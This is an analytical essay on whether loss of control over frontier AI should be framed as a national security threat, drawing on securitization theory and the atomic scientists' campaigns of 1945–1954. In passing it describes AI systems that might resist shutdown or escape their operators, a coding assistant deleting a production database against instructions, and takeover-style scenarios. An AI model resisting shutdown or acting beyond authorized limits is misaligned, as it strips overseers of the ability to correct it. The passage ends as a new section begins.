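# Presenting loss of control over frontier AI as a national security threat

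## What it means to call loss of control a security threat

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, able to write software, do research and work through long tasks with little supervision. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its authorized limits and its operators can no longer stop or correct it. Some people who fear this have tried to win over defense and intelligence officials by describing it as a threat to national security. They want the attention, money and legal powers that governments reserve for such threats. Their critics, many of whom share the fear, expect officials to interpret the message as a warning about China and build the technology faster.

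This dispute predates frontier AI. Some of the physicists behind the atomic bomb took a similar warning to Washington in 1945, and environmentalists tried the national security argument in the late 1980s. Scholars of international relations have a theory of how such arguments succeed, and some are fairly pessimistic about what happens afterwards.

### Loss of control, misuse and unreliable weapons

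In misuse, a person such as a terrorist or an agent of a hostile government directs an AI system to do harm and the system obeys, so someone is still in control. An unreliable weapon, such as a drone that mistakes a school bus for a tank, is badly built, but a commander who learns of the fault can ground the fleet. In loss of control, nobody ordered the harm, and ordering the system to stop does not work. Real events can combine these dangers. A thief who steals a model may lose control of it, and so may an army that puts a model in charge of its networks. The dangers still need different remedies. Better security against theft, for example, does not help when a system's rightful owner cannot switch it off.

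Official definitions of loss of control disagree about how severe a failure must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, compared the main ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. When a coding assistant wiped a production database against explicit instructions, that was loss of control under the European definition but not the report's, because people easily regained control of the system. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, covering any system that behaves contrary to its operators'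 instructions.

Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control in place of a single threshold. "Deviation" does some harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained, but only with difficulty and perhaps with great resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction. To place scenarios on this scale, they went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate the damage. Four of the 12 end in extinction. The others include pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure.

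Stix and colleagues use a standard that should interest anyone who wants to persuade a security official. It comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies drew up in 2011 and which set thresholds for national-level events. The highest economic threshold was $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios would cost around $30 billion, so all of them exceed the threshold, and most don't involve human extinction. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the scenarios come from people who were imagining disasters, and Stix and colleagues didn't estimate how likely any of them is.

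Defense departments already use the phrase "loss of control" to mean other things. The same researchers found American defense documents that use it for an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, stolen or compromised information, mishaps in air combat, and interference with command and control. Several of these meanings involve an enemy. An advocate and a general can therefore agree that loss of control is a grave danger while having quite different events in mind.

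### How a problem becomes a security problem

In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave the standard account of how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat. They called the process securitization, which means persuading an audience that an issue threatens survival and so justifies measures outside normal politics. A speaker with enough standing to be heard claims that something, called the referent object, may not survive. The speaker then asks for extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or powers that a legislature would ordinarily refuse, and the audience decides whether to grant them.

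In this theory, the speech is itself an act. The three theorists compared it, in a passage that E-International Relations quotes, to betting, making a promise or naming a ship. The speech needs the audience's agreement, as a bet needs someone to take it. Until the audience agrees, the speaker has made only what the theorists call a securitizing move, and many of these moves fail.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a securitized issue need not truly endanger a state's survival. Someone only has to portray it as such a danger and persuade others. This matters for AI because scholars still dispute the danger. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found many bold claims with thin support, and described the idea of AI surpassing human control as highly contested. They ran their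 search in September 2024, so their review doesn't cover what AI systems have done since. The securitization framework helps explain which warnings succeed, but not which ones deserve to.

The claim "An AI system that nobody can shut down could destroy us, and we must act before anyone builds it" means different things depending on who "us" is.

Suppose a retired general says the sentence to a committee of Congress, and "us" means the United States. The nation is then the referent object. The audience is small and easy to identify: the president, a few committees, and the heads of some agencies. They can grant secret testing, compulsory access to companies' models, limits on publication, and even a state-run project. Success would be easy to see because it would be an order or a line in a budget. However, the word "anyone" is ambiguous. The general may have meant any laboratory, including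 American ones, but listeners whose job is to watch foreign rivals can take it to mean "China", which turns the sentence into a reason to build the thing first.

Now suppose a group of scientists says it, and "us" means humanity. Something close to this happened in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "Anyone" now includes one's own side, so the fitting measures are joint ones, such as agreed limits on development or an intergovernmental agency that registers and monitors the most capable systems. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments would accept such an agency only if securitization came first. Because no single government represents humanity, the scientists have to persuade several rival governments at about the same time. Ursula von der Leyen, the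 president of the European Commission, did repeat the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, as Bareis and colleagues note. But repeating the warning is not enough to count as acceptance, which in the scheme means consenting to measures that one would otherwise refuse.

Security can also be discussed in the milder language of risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five texts about AI by American government bodies, technical experts and news outlets, and separated the language of threat (an adversary, urgency, exceptional measures) from the language of risk (diffuse dangers that need indefinite management). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI fits the language of risk. Regulation terms made up 20.32% of its codes, and militarization terms made up 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress,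 the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the commissioners mentioned China 696 times. These counts measure vocabulary and are little guide to effects, but they illustrate that a policy can mention national security without securitizing AI. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results, which is roughly what regulators ask of drug companies and aircraft makers in ordinary times.

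### Nation against humanity

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing threatened is larger than any one state. Buzan and Wæver (2009) added the idea to securitization theory in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*. The theory had concentrated on states and similar groups because such groups easily cast one another as threats, and because a speaker who appeals on behalf of everyone struggles to find an audience.

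Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations who died in 2023, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states keep failing to take extraordinary action against dangers to all of humankind. In his abstract, which appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that the great powers decide, because no world authority can speak for humanity, and that their response depends on which of two stories prevails among them. If the story is about humanity's survival, they have room to agree. If it is about national survival, each puts its own power first and fears its rival more than the common danger. Three conditions influence which story prevails: the stability of the distribution of power, the strength of the domestic groups that press each story on their government, and leaders' beliefs about threats.

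Sears studied three cases: the attempt at international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations (1968–1972), and AI from 2014 on. The atomic case fits his thesis best, since the plans for international control failed and the great powers built arsenals. The AI case was unfinished when he wrote. Biological weapons fit worst, because states agreed to ban them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see this as support for national framings, since governments gave up their own programs on national security grounds before they negotiated a treaty. The United States ended its program because it wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, which also made other countries a little safer.

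So the historical base is narrow, and advocates have little influence over two of Sears's three conditions, the distribution of power and the beliefs of leaders. Rivalry may produce both the national story and the failure to cooperate, in which case the wording of a briefing matters much less than the thesis suggests. Advocates might be able to affect the third condition, the strength of domestic groups, so it is the relevant one for anyone deciding how to pitch loss of control to the Pentagon.

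Other scholars explain the same failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that the system of sovereign states assumes history will go on indefinitely, so officials reinterpret a warning that humanity may end as something states can live with. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, stresses disagreement about the facts. Its companion post, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, explains that when the nuclear bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat. On this account, better evidence would help more than better framing.

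The ozone layer is a difficult case for the view that security language is necessary to make states act. Sears counted it among the cases in which states did act. But The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports the view of the scholar Levy that the American response of the late 1980s worked partly because people saw a plain public health and chemical hazard, and because nobody had raised a security alarm, which would have drawn attention to the costs.

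Defenders of the national framing have a decent answer to Sears. A nation cannot survive the extinction of its citizens, which is why *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes national and existential security as distinct but often intertwined. An AI system that escapes its operators first threatens the state that built it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that if officials see the system itself as the threat, selfish precautions can protect other countries as a side effect and open the way to cooperation. But the same security apparatus works against precaution and cooperation if officials see the threat as a rival getting the system first. On this view, the referent object matters less than what officials think they are defending it from. That seems right, and the question is then whether a security institution can stay focused on a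 threat that is not another state.

### A threat without an enemy

Around 1990, some American environmentalists and scholars proposed redefining national security to cover ecological damage. Daniel Deudney, then at Princeton, objected in the journal *Millennium* in 1990 and more briefly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. He listed four differences between environmental harm and the organized violence that armies exist to deal with. First, they are different types of threat, since not everything that kills people is a security matter. Second, environmental harm is not particularly national in its causes or its victims. Third, it is almost never intentional. Fourth, the two call for opposite kinds of organization. Armed forces are secretive, hierarchical and centralized, and train their staff to kill and destroy, whereas environmental repair involves nearly everyone and changes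 how people build, farm and dispose of waste.

Loss of control differs from environmental damage in some ways. A runaway AI system might attack networks or help to start a war, which is much closer to violence than soil erosion is, and perhaps a few dozen laboratories would need supervision, which is easier than supervising every farm and factory. But Deudney's objection about intention still applies, because no foreign government plans the escape of an AI system. The people who could cause the accident are engineers at home, some of them perhaps working for the military. The system itself may pursue a goal and resist shutdown, which makes it more like an opponent than a hurricane is. Yet it has no capital city to threaten and no diplomats to bargain with, so eighty years of practicing deterrence may not prepare an institution to deal with it.

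Deudney made this last point about pollution, where "we", not "they", are the enemy. He predicted that people who think of pollution as a security threat will resent foreigners' pollution more than their own. Americans might worry about deforestation in Brazil and forget the forests they had cut down themselves. The critics' main fear about AI is similar, that Americans will worry about Chinese laboratories and overlook their own. Deudney also doubted that the urgency would last, because crises call for quick resolution and a mobilized public loses patience. He thought crash programs were often bad ones, and gave the example of the proposed synthetic fuels program that came out of the 1970s energy crisis.

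Security institutions already plan for things that no enemy intends. The 2011 risk assessment covered earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and technological hazards as well as attacks. Armed forces investigate crashes and keep safety rules for their own weapons. Intelligence services exist largely to prevent surprise, whatever its source, and they worry constantly about insiders, trusted people who turn their access against the organization. An insider is a rather good model for a misbehaving AI system, because both have legitimate access and motives that are hard to read. The defenses against insiders are familiar. Organizations give them no more access than their task requires, watch what they do, and keep a way to cut them off. Stix and colleagues recommend much the same for AI, including the old security rule of least privilege.

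Even environmentalists won more support from security institutions than Deudney might have liked. He himself reported that Congress had adopted a $200 million proposal by Senator Sam Nunn to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. A few years later, according to a Wilson Center report, the Clinton administration had a Defense Department office for "Environmental Security" and a directorate for global environmental affairs at the National Security Council. So security institutions can take up a threat that involves no enemy, although these offices and budgets do not show that they handled it well or would have kept it a priority once a real enemy appeared. This is enough to reject the claim that such institutions cannot plan for loss of control, but Deudney's weaker claim, that their habits will pull them back towards hostile states, could still be true.

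### What advocates claim and what critics fear

Advocates of the security framing say it has four benefits, and critics say it has four drawbacks. This report tests each claim against the record from the atomic scientists to the summer of 2026.

The first gain is attention. A president who will never read a technical paper on AI may read a threat briefing, and even Deudney called the sense of urgency around national security enviable. The second is resources, because defense budgets are large and Nunn's $200 million shows that the security label can bring funding. The third, legal authority and access to secrets, is the hardest for advocates to get elsewhere. Governments can use national security grounds to compel companies to act, and officials with clearances can see what intelligence services know about other countries' AI programs. Finally, advocates expect support across parties, because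 Republicans and Democrats who agree on little else often vote together on defense. The bill by Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, shows that loss of control can attract such support, but it doesn't show that security language is the reason.

Critics of calling loss of control a security threat worry most that officials will recast the threat as a foreign rival. They fear that when advocates warn about AI itself, officials will hear a warning about China and treat AI as something to win. They most often cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which casts the United States as defender of the free world against rivals such as China.

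That would lead to racing through the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress launch a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up artificial general intelligence. The commission's whole subject is rivalry with China, so its recommendation is poor evidence that warnings about loss of control persuade anyone to race. It does show that officials who already wanted to race had a concrete proposal to support. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an extreme case in which a state strikes a rival's data centers before the rival can gain an insurmountable lead.

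Classification legally restricts information to people with a government security clearance. It lets officials learn more, but it also limits what outsiders can check. If a model evades its operators during a classified test, voters may never hear about it, and neither may the researchers best able to explain why it happened.

Finally, calling loss of control a security threat can drive away civilian and foreign allies. Academics and campaigners who distrust the military may abandon a cause that it has adopted. Foreign governments, whose cooperation any limit on AI would eventually need, may conclude that the United States is using "safety" as a pretext for gaining an advantage.

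## How the atomic scientists dealt with the defense establishment, 1945–1954

In the early summer of 1945, a few scientists knew that the United States would soon have an atomic bomb, and some of them thought it would make the country less safe. Most worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret program that General Leslie Groves ran for the Army. Over the next nine years they tried to persuade the government in three ways. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, advised it from the inside. Less senior colleagues appealed to the public through the Federation of American Scientists, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Emergency Committee that Albert Einstein chaired from 1946. Many of them also lobbied Congress. The lobbyists won a fight over who would run atomic energy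 at home, but the scientists lost nearly all their other fights.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr appealed directly to government leaders before any of the other atomic scientists did. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and asked both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on international control of atomic weapons and the materials and science behind them. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

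### The Franck Report

On June 2, 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton told the staff of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory what the Interim Committee, the government's advisory group on the bomb, had concluded so far. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a flurry of activity afterward. Within nine days, a committee of seven under the chemist and physicist James Franck had written a reply. Its members included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the text and later edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

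*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) made a national security case from the first page. The scientists wrote that they lived with a vision of Pearl Harbor repeated a thousandfold in every major American city. They then considered how the country might protect itself on its own. They argued that secrecy would fail within a few years, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic science. Cornering the world's uranium would fail too, since the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, was unlikely to have none. A larger stockpile would not help much, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. The only remaining protection was to scatter American industry and city dwellers so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. The committee admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, which helped its case by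 making international control seem less burdensome.

Franck's committee advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. It argued that if a nation secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it, other countries would not trust that nation to lead the effort to abolish it. It thought a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, would be a better start to that effort.

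The committee also had an argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should want it to start as late as possible. Other countries would join in more slowly if they had to guess whether the bomb worked, and in five or six years America could have a substantial stockpile. The argument was clever because it let idealists and hawks accept the same advice. But the two arguments supported the same advice only until Hiroshima. After that, anyone persuaded by the need for a head start had a good reason to build bombs faster.

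Nobody in authority took the advice. Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who made up the Interim Committee's scientific panel, wrote in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wrote that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems that the bomb raised. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its position on June 21. The Army kept the Franck Report secret until early 1946, when Rabinowitch asked for its release to help a lobbying campaign, and even then a censor cut some passages.

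The Chicago scientists predicted fairly accurately that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant, who were government insiders, had given the secretary of war a similar estimate in September 1944. But the government mostly believed Groves, who usually said twenty years. His forecast assumed that America and its allies could buy up nearly all the good uranium ore. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that he treated this effort as a state secret, so hardly anyone could challenge the assumption.

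### How civilian control came with "restricted data"

In October 1945 the administration's supporters in Congress introduced the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Oppenheimer, Bush and Conant supported the bill, but most of the scientists who had worked under them did not.

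The bill's opponents organized fast. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes telegrams from Chicago to Los Alamos and an agreement among the four main project sites to send people to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week. About thirty scientists went before the end of the year. They wanted civilians in charge, thought secrecy would damage research, and hoped for international control. Their slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!" Time reported that a succession of scientists objected to the bill's security provisions before congressional committees.

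President Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. Garisto credits the scientists, and the timing is consistent with that, but Truman's budget officials also disliked the bill because it would have made the commission too independent of the president. On December 20, Brien McMahon, an ambitious new senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill that favored civilian control and the spread of scientific information.

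Some opponents of secrecy also used security arguments. In August 1945, with Groves's approval, the Army had published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project. Szilard and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, attacked it for revealing too much to the Soviets. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the two men wanted to discredit the Army's management. Their criticism had some merit, since the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. But telling senators that the Army was careless with secrets was likely to make them ask for stricter rules.

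In February 1946, newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Groves may have been their source. The public wanted the military to have a larger role, and Truman stopped backing civilian control. Senators rewrote the information section of McMahon's bill and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, as the scientists had asked, and a military committee alongside it.

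The act also created a legal category called "restricted data". It covers all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material that goes into them, or using that material to generate power, except what the government has chosen to release. Unlike most government secrets, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, without an official deciding to classify it, so lawyers later spoke of a "born secret" doctrine. On a literal reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design without ever seeing a government document may not publish it. American courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government got an injunction that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

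The scientists had lobbied in Washington partly to free research from military secrecy, but the resulting law extended secrecy to ideas. Before the war, Szilard had himself urged physicists not to publish their fission research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) cites work by Katja Grace that found his efforts probably helped to develop later censorship. The lobbying still improved the outcome, because the May–Johnson bill would have brought strict secrecy and a stronger military role.

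Secrecy did harm that its supporters did not intend. The act cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Britain built its own. Secrecy also confused the American military. In January 1946 staff officers drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities with 98 atomic bombs and keep another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The Joint Chiefs of Staff officially complained that Groves was withholding intelligence from them.

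### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

While the lobbyists worked on Congress, Oppenheimer had his best chance to influence policy from inside the government. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee on international control of atomic energy under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The committee appointed a board of consultants that included Oppenheimer. He taught the other members the physics and then drafted most of their plan, which they finished in March.

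*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Acheson's committee saw little hope in a treaty that merely outlawed atomic weapons, because a reactor that makes electricity can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. Under the plan, any country running a dangerous plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever it claimed the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country could seize them all if the agreement collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory, drawing on Wellerstein's book, attributes the plan's philosophy largely to Oppenheimer.

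The plan had weaknesses. Oppenheimer relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing nuclear fuel with another form of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this would not work well enough. The United States would also hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, and could keep making bombs for much of that time. Even so, the plan would have required the only nuclear power to give up its monopoly, and the State Department published it as a serious proposal.

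Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He revised the plan to return mining to private companies, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He also wanted the plan to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Wallace complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

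The Soviets answered Baruch's plan with one that would have banned atomic weapons and required existing ones, in practice the American ones, to be destroyed within three months. Historians think that by the second half of 1946 neither side expected an agreement. In December the United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

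The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023) blames the plan's failure on American leaders, who rejected the scientists' warnings and sought a short-term advantage over the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat it. Stalin had committed himself to a bomb in August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it what to attack. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. That is fairly strong evidence, though Baruch's terms were a poor test of Stalin's willingness, because even a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement might have refused them. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, presenting the danger better would not have saved the plan. That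 would count against Sears's view that such cases depend on whether the danger is presented as a threat to the nation or to humanity.

### Whether fear helped

The scientists deliberately frightened people. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), the standard history of their movement, lists the points they stressed: nobody could keep a monopoly on the bomb, nobody could defend against it, and an arms race would probably destroy civilization. Baruch also used fear, telling the United Nations in June 1946 that failure would condemn every man "to be the slave of fear" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

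The argument for frightening people is that the government did respond to public fear. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Acheson–Lilienthal report, whose proposal would have looked absurd in ordinary times, got as far as it did partly because the public and the elite had come to see atomic weapons as a threat to whole cities. They also report that domestic pressure made Truman commit to the principle of international control before Byrnes had asked Moscow for anything in return.

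The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* that the scientists' campaign prepared Americans emotionally for a policy of nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism. People who dread an atomic attack may well want more bombs when they hear that the Soviets are hostile and full of spies. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a long history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gave campaigners much more credit, arguing that public pressure helped to restrain governments for decades. The two historians were partly studying different things, since Boyer focused mainly on the culture of the late 1940s and Wittner followed the movement to the end of the Cold War and beyond.

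The other side could easily use the same facts, as Groves did in January 1946. He told Congress that the choice was between an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons and "exclusive supremacy" for America and its dependable allies. If such weapons were to exist, he wanted "the best, the biggest and the most". A campaigner for international control could have agreed with his description of the danger and even with his two choices, but once people stopped believing in the agreement, the only choice left was supremacy.

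Several American generals wanted a preventive war while the Soviets had no bomb. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, argued that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviets accept controls on atomic weapons. He thought it worth threatening a smaller war because he feared an atomic one.

At least some military officers worried that fear of atomic war would weaken public support for fighting one. One Joint Chiefs report warned that telling Americans about the horrors of future war could endanger the country's security, because people in police states would not hear the same message.

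Opinion polls from the period give some support to each reading:

| When | What Americans told pollsters |
|---|---|
| September 1945 | About 70% did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought America could not keep it for long |
| October 1945 | 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council |
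| 1947 | A majority thought the bomb made war less likely, and a majority would have been willing to start an atomic war |
| October 1947 | About 60% thought the Soviet Union was making atomic bombs in quantity, which it was not |

Zaidi and Dafoe, who collected these figures, conclude that public opinion was neither uniform nor coherent. Most people seem to have liked the idea of an agreement but disliked what it would require. The polls can't show what effect the scientists' warnings had, because nobody compared people who had heard them with people who had not, and the 1945 surveys came before most of the campaign. I suspect fear helped get international control onto the agenda but did little to keep it there.

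### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

By 1947 several of the most prominent scientists were part of the system they had hoped to change. Oppenheimer had given up on the negotiations and asked the new American delegate to withdraw from them. He also chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers that advised the commission under the Atomic Energy Act. Conant and Fermi were members.

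After the Soviet test of August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others pressed for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against it. They doubted that anyone yet knew how to build such a bomb and thought ordinary atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never build one, because it could become an instrument of genocide. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil in any light and wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it. The committee still wanted more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

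Almost all of this happened in secret, so the advisers could not appeal to the public, which had helped the scientists in 1945. Their old allies had also come to favor the hydrogen bomb. McMahon, who now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, lobbied Truman hard for it, and Acheson, by then secretary of state, supported going ahead. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work would continue. Twelve physicists publicly asked for a promise never to use the weapon first, but only after the decision had been made. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

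Historians still argue about whether the advisers were right. Herbert York, a weapons physicist, later concluded that the United States could have waited without much danger. David Holloway's research on the Soviet program suggests that American restraint would not have stopped Stalin, whose scientists were already working on the problem, though this could be true even if York was right.

Oppenheimer kept arguing for more openness. In "Atomic Weapons and American Policy," published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1953, he wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviets' two-thousandth. That November William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and held a closed hearing in April and May 1954.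 The evidence included his left-wing associations before the war, which the government had known about for years, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. His lawyers lacked clearances, so they could not see some of the documents.

The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb had disturbed the majority. The commission agreed, four to one, on June 29, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. Its majority cited his character and associations and said it was not punishing his opinions, but many scientists did not believe this. In 2022 the US secretary of energy voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

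An adviser with a security clearance knows things that campaigners do not, but officials can revoke the clearance, and other advisers who hold one will notice. Oppenheimer lost his in 1954 even though he had cooperated with officials, helping to plan the use of the bomb and backing the Army's bill in 1945.

### Inside advice, public campaigns and lobbying

The lobbyists succeeded in 1945 under unusually good conditions. They had a specific bill to stop, a senator who wanted a cause, and enormous prestige. International control needed the consent of Stalin as well as Congress, so its failure does not prove that public campaigning or inside advice was a worse method than lobbying. The methods also interfered with each other. The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 American scientists put far more thought and energy into civilian control than into examining their government's plans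 for international control. The dispute over the May–Johnson bill divided senior scientists from junior ones just when they needed to work together.

Officials could be contemptuous of both kinds of scientist. The diplomat George Kennan reported in 1946 that members of the movement were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting in which Oppenheimer spoke of having blood on his hands. Zaidi and Dafoe note that scientists usually reacted to events. They had no good answer to the spy scare or to Baruch's appointment because they were not among the people close to Truman who made the decisions.

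Physicists had more success later. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits them with helping to achieve limits on nuclear testing and missile defenses, sometimes alongside Soviet colleagues. They were asking for less than international control of atomic energy, and by then both superpowers had large arsenals and something to gain from restraint.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

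Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They conclude that a sufficiently frightening technology can make radical proposals respectable for a while, and that even hard-headed officials may support them, though often weakly or cynically. They think technical experts should have a central role and learn more about politics. They warn that secrecy damages a government's own thinking and gives power to whoever controls the information, as it did for Groves. But they acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps, because leaders can make concessions in private that voters would punish.

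Their suggestion to look for officials close to retirement is more speculative. It rests on only two men, Stimson, the secretary of war, and Byrnes, who both became keener on international control as their careers were ending. There is also some tension between their practical advice and their judgment that better policymaking would probably not have saved international control. They acknowledge that the episode is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

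Comparisons of this kind are common. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance, and some American officials have gone further and called for a Manhattan Project for AI. The scholars whom Hatz reviewed name several limits:

- AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas an atomic bomb is a weapon.
- Private companies develop most AI. Governments paid for and controlled the early nuclear programs.
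- Software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Uranium has to come out of the ground, and a nuclear test is difficult to hide.
- AI changes faster than treaties and institutions do.
- People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has had the effect that Hiroshima had in 1945.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, while nobody can see a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. That would make it harder to persuade a defense ministry to accept restraint. In 2021, they also contrasted the secrecy around the bomb with the openness of AI research, but leading companies have since become much less open about their methods.

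Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ. The Baruch Plan can serve as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead, and the Acheson–Lilienthal report can make bold ideas easier to discuss, without anyone claiming that AI is like uranium. This is a fair defense of studying the history but, as Hatz accepts, a weaker one of copying nuclear institutions.

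For loss of control, the most important difference between an atomic bomb and AI is that a bomb does not act on its own. Zaidi and Dafoe touch on this when they write that accidents with nuclear weapons are probably easier to manage because bombs are not intelligent systems that adapt. Franck's committee warned about what other governments would do with the bomb, so an official who heard the warning and thought of the Soviet Union had understood it correctly. An official who heard a warning about loss of control and thought of China would miss the danger from American systems.

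## Papers that put superintelligence before security officials, 2024–2025

Franck's committee warned officials about a bomb they were already building, but the people who took warnings about AI to Washington in 2024 and 2025 had to describe machines that did not exist yet. They called these machines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses them. Over about thirteen months, five texts presented this prospect to a security audience, and their authors disagree about what makes it frightening.

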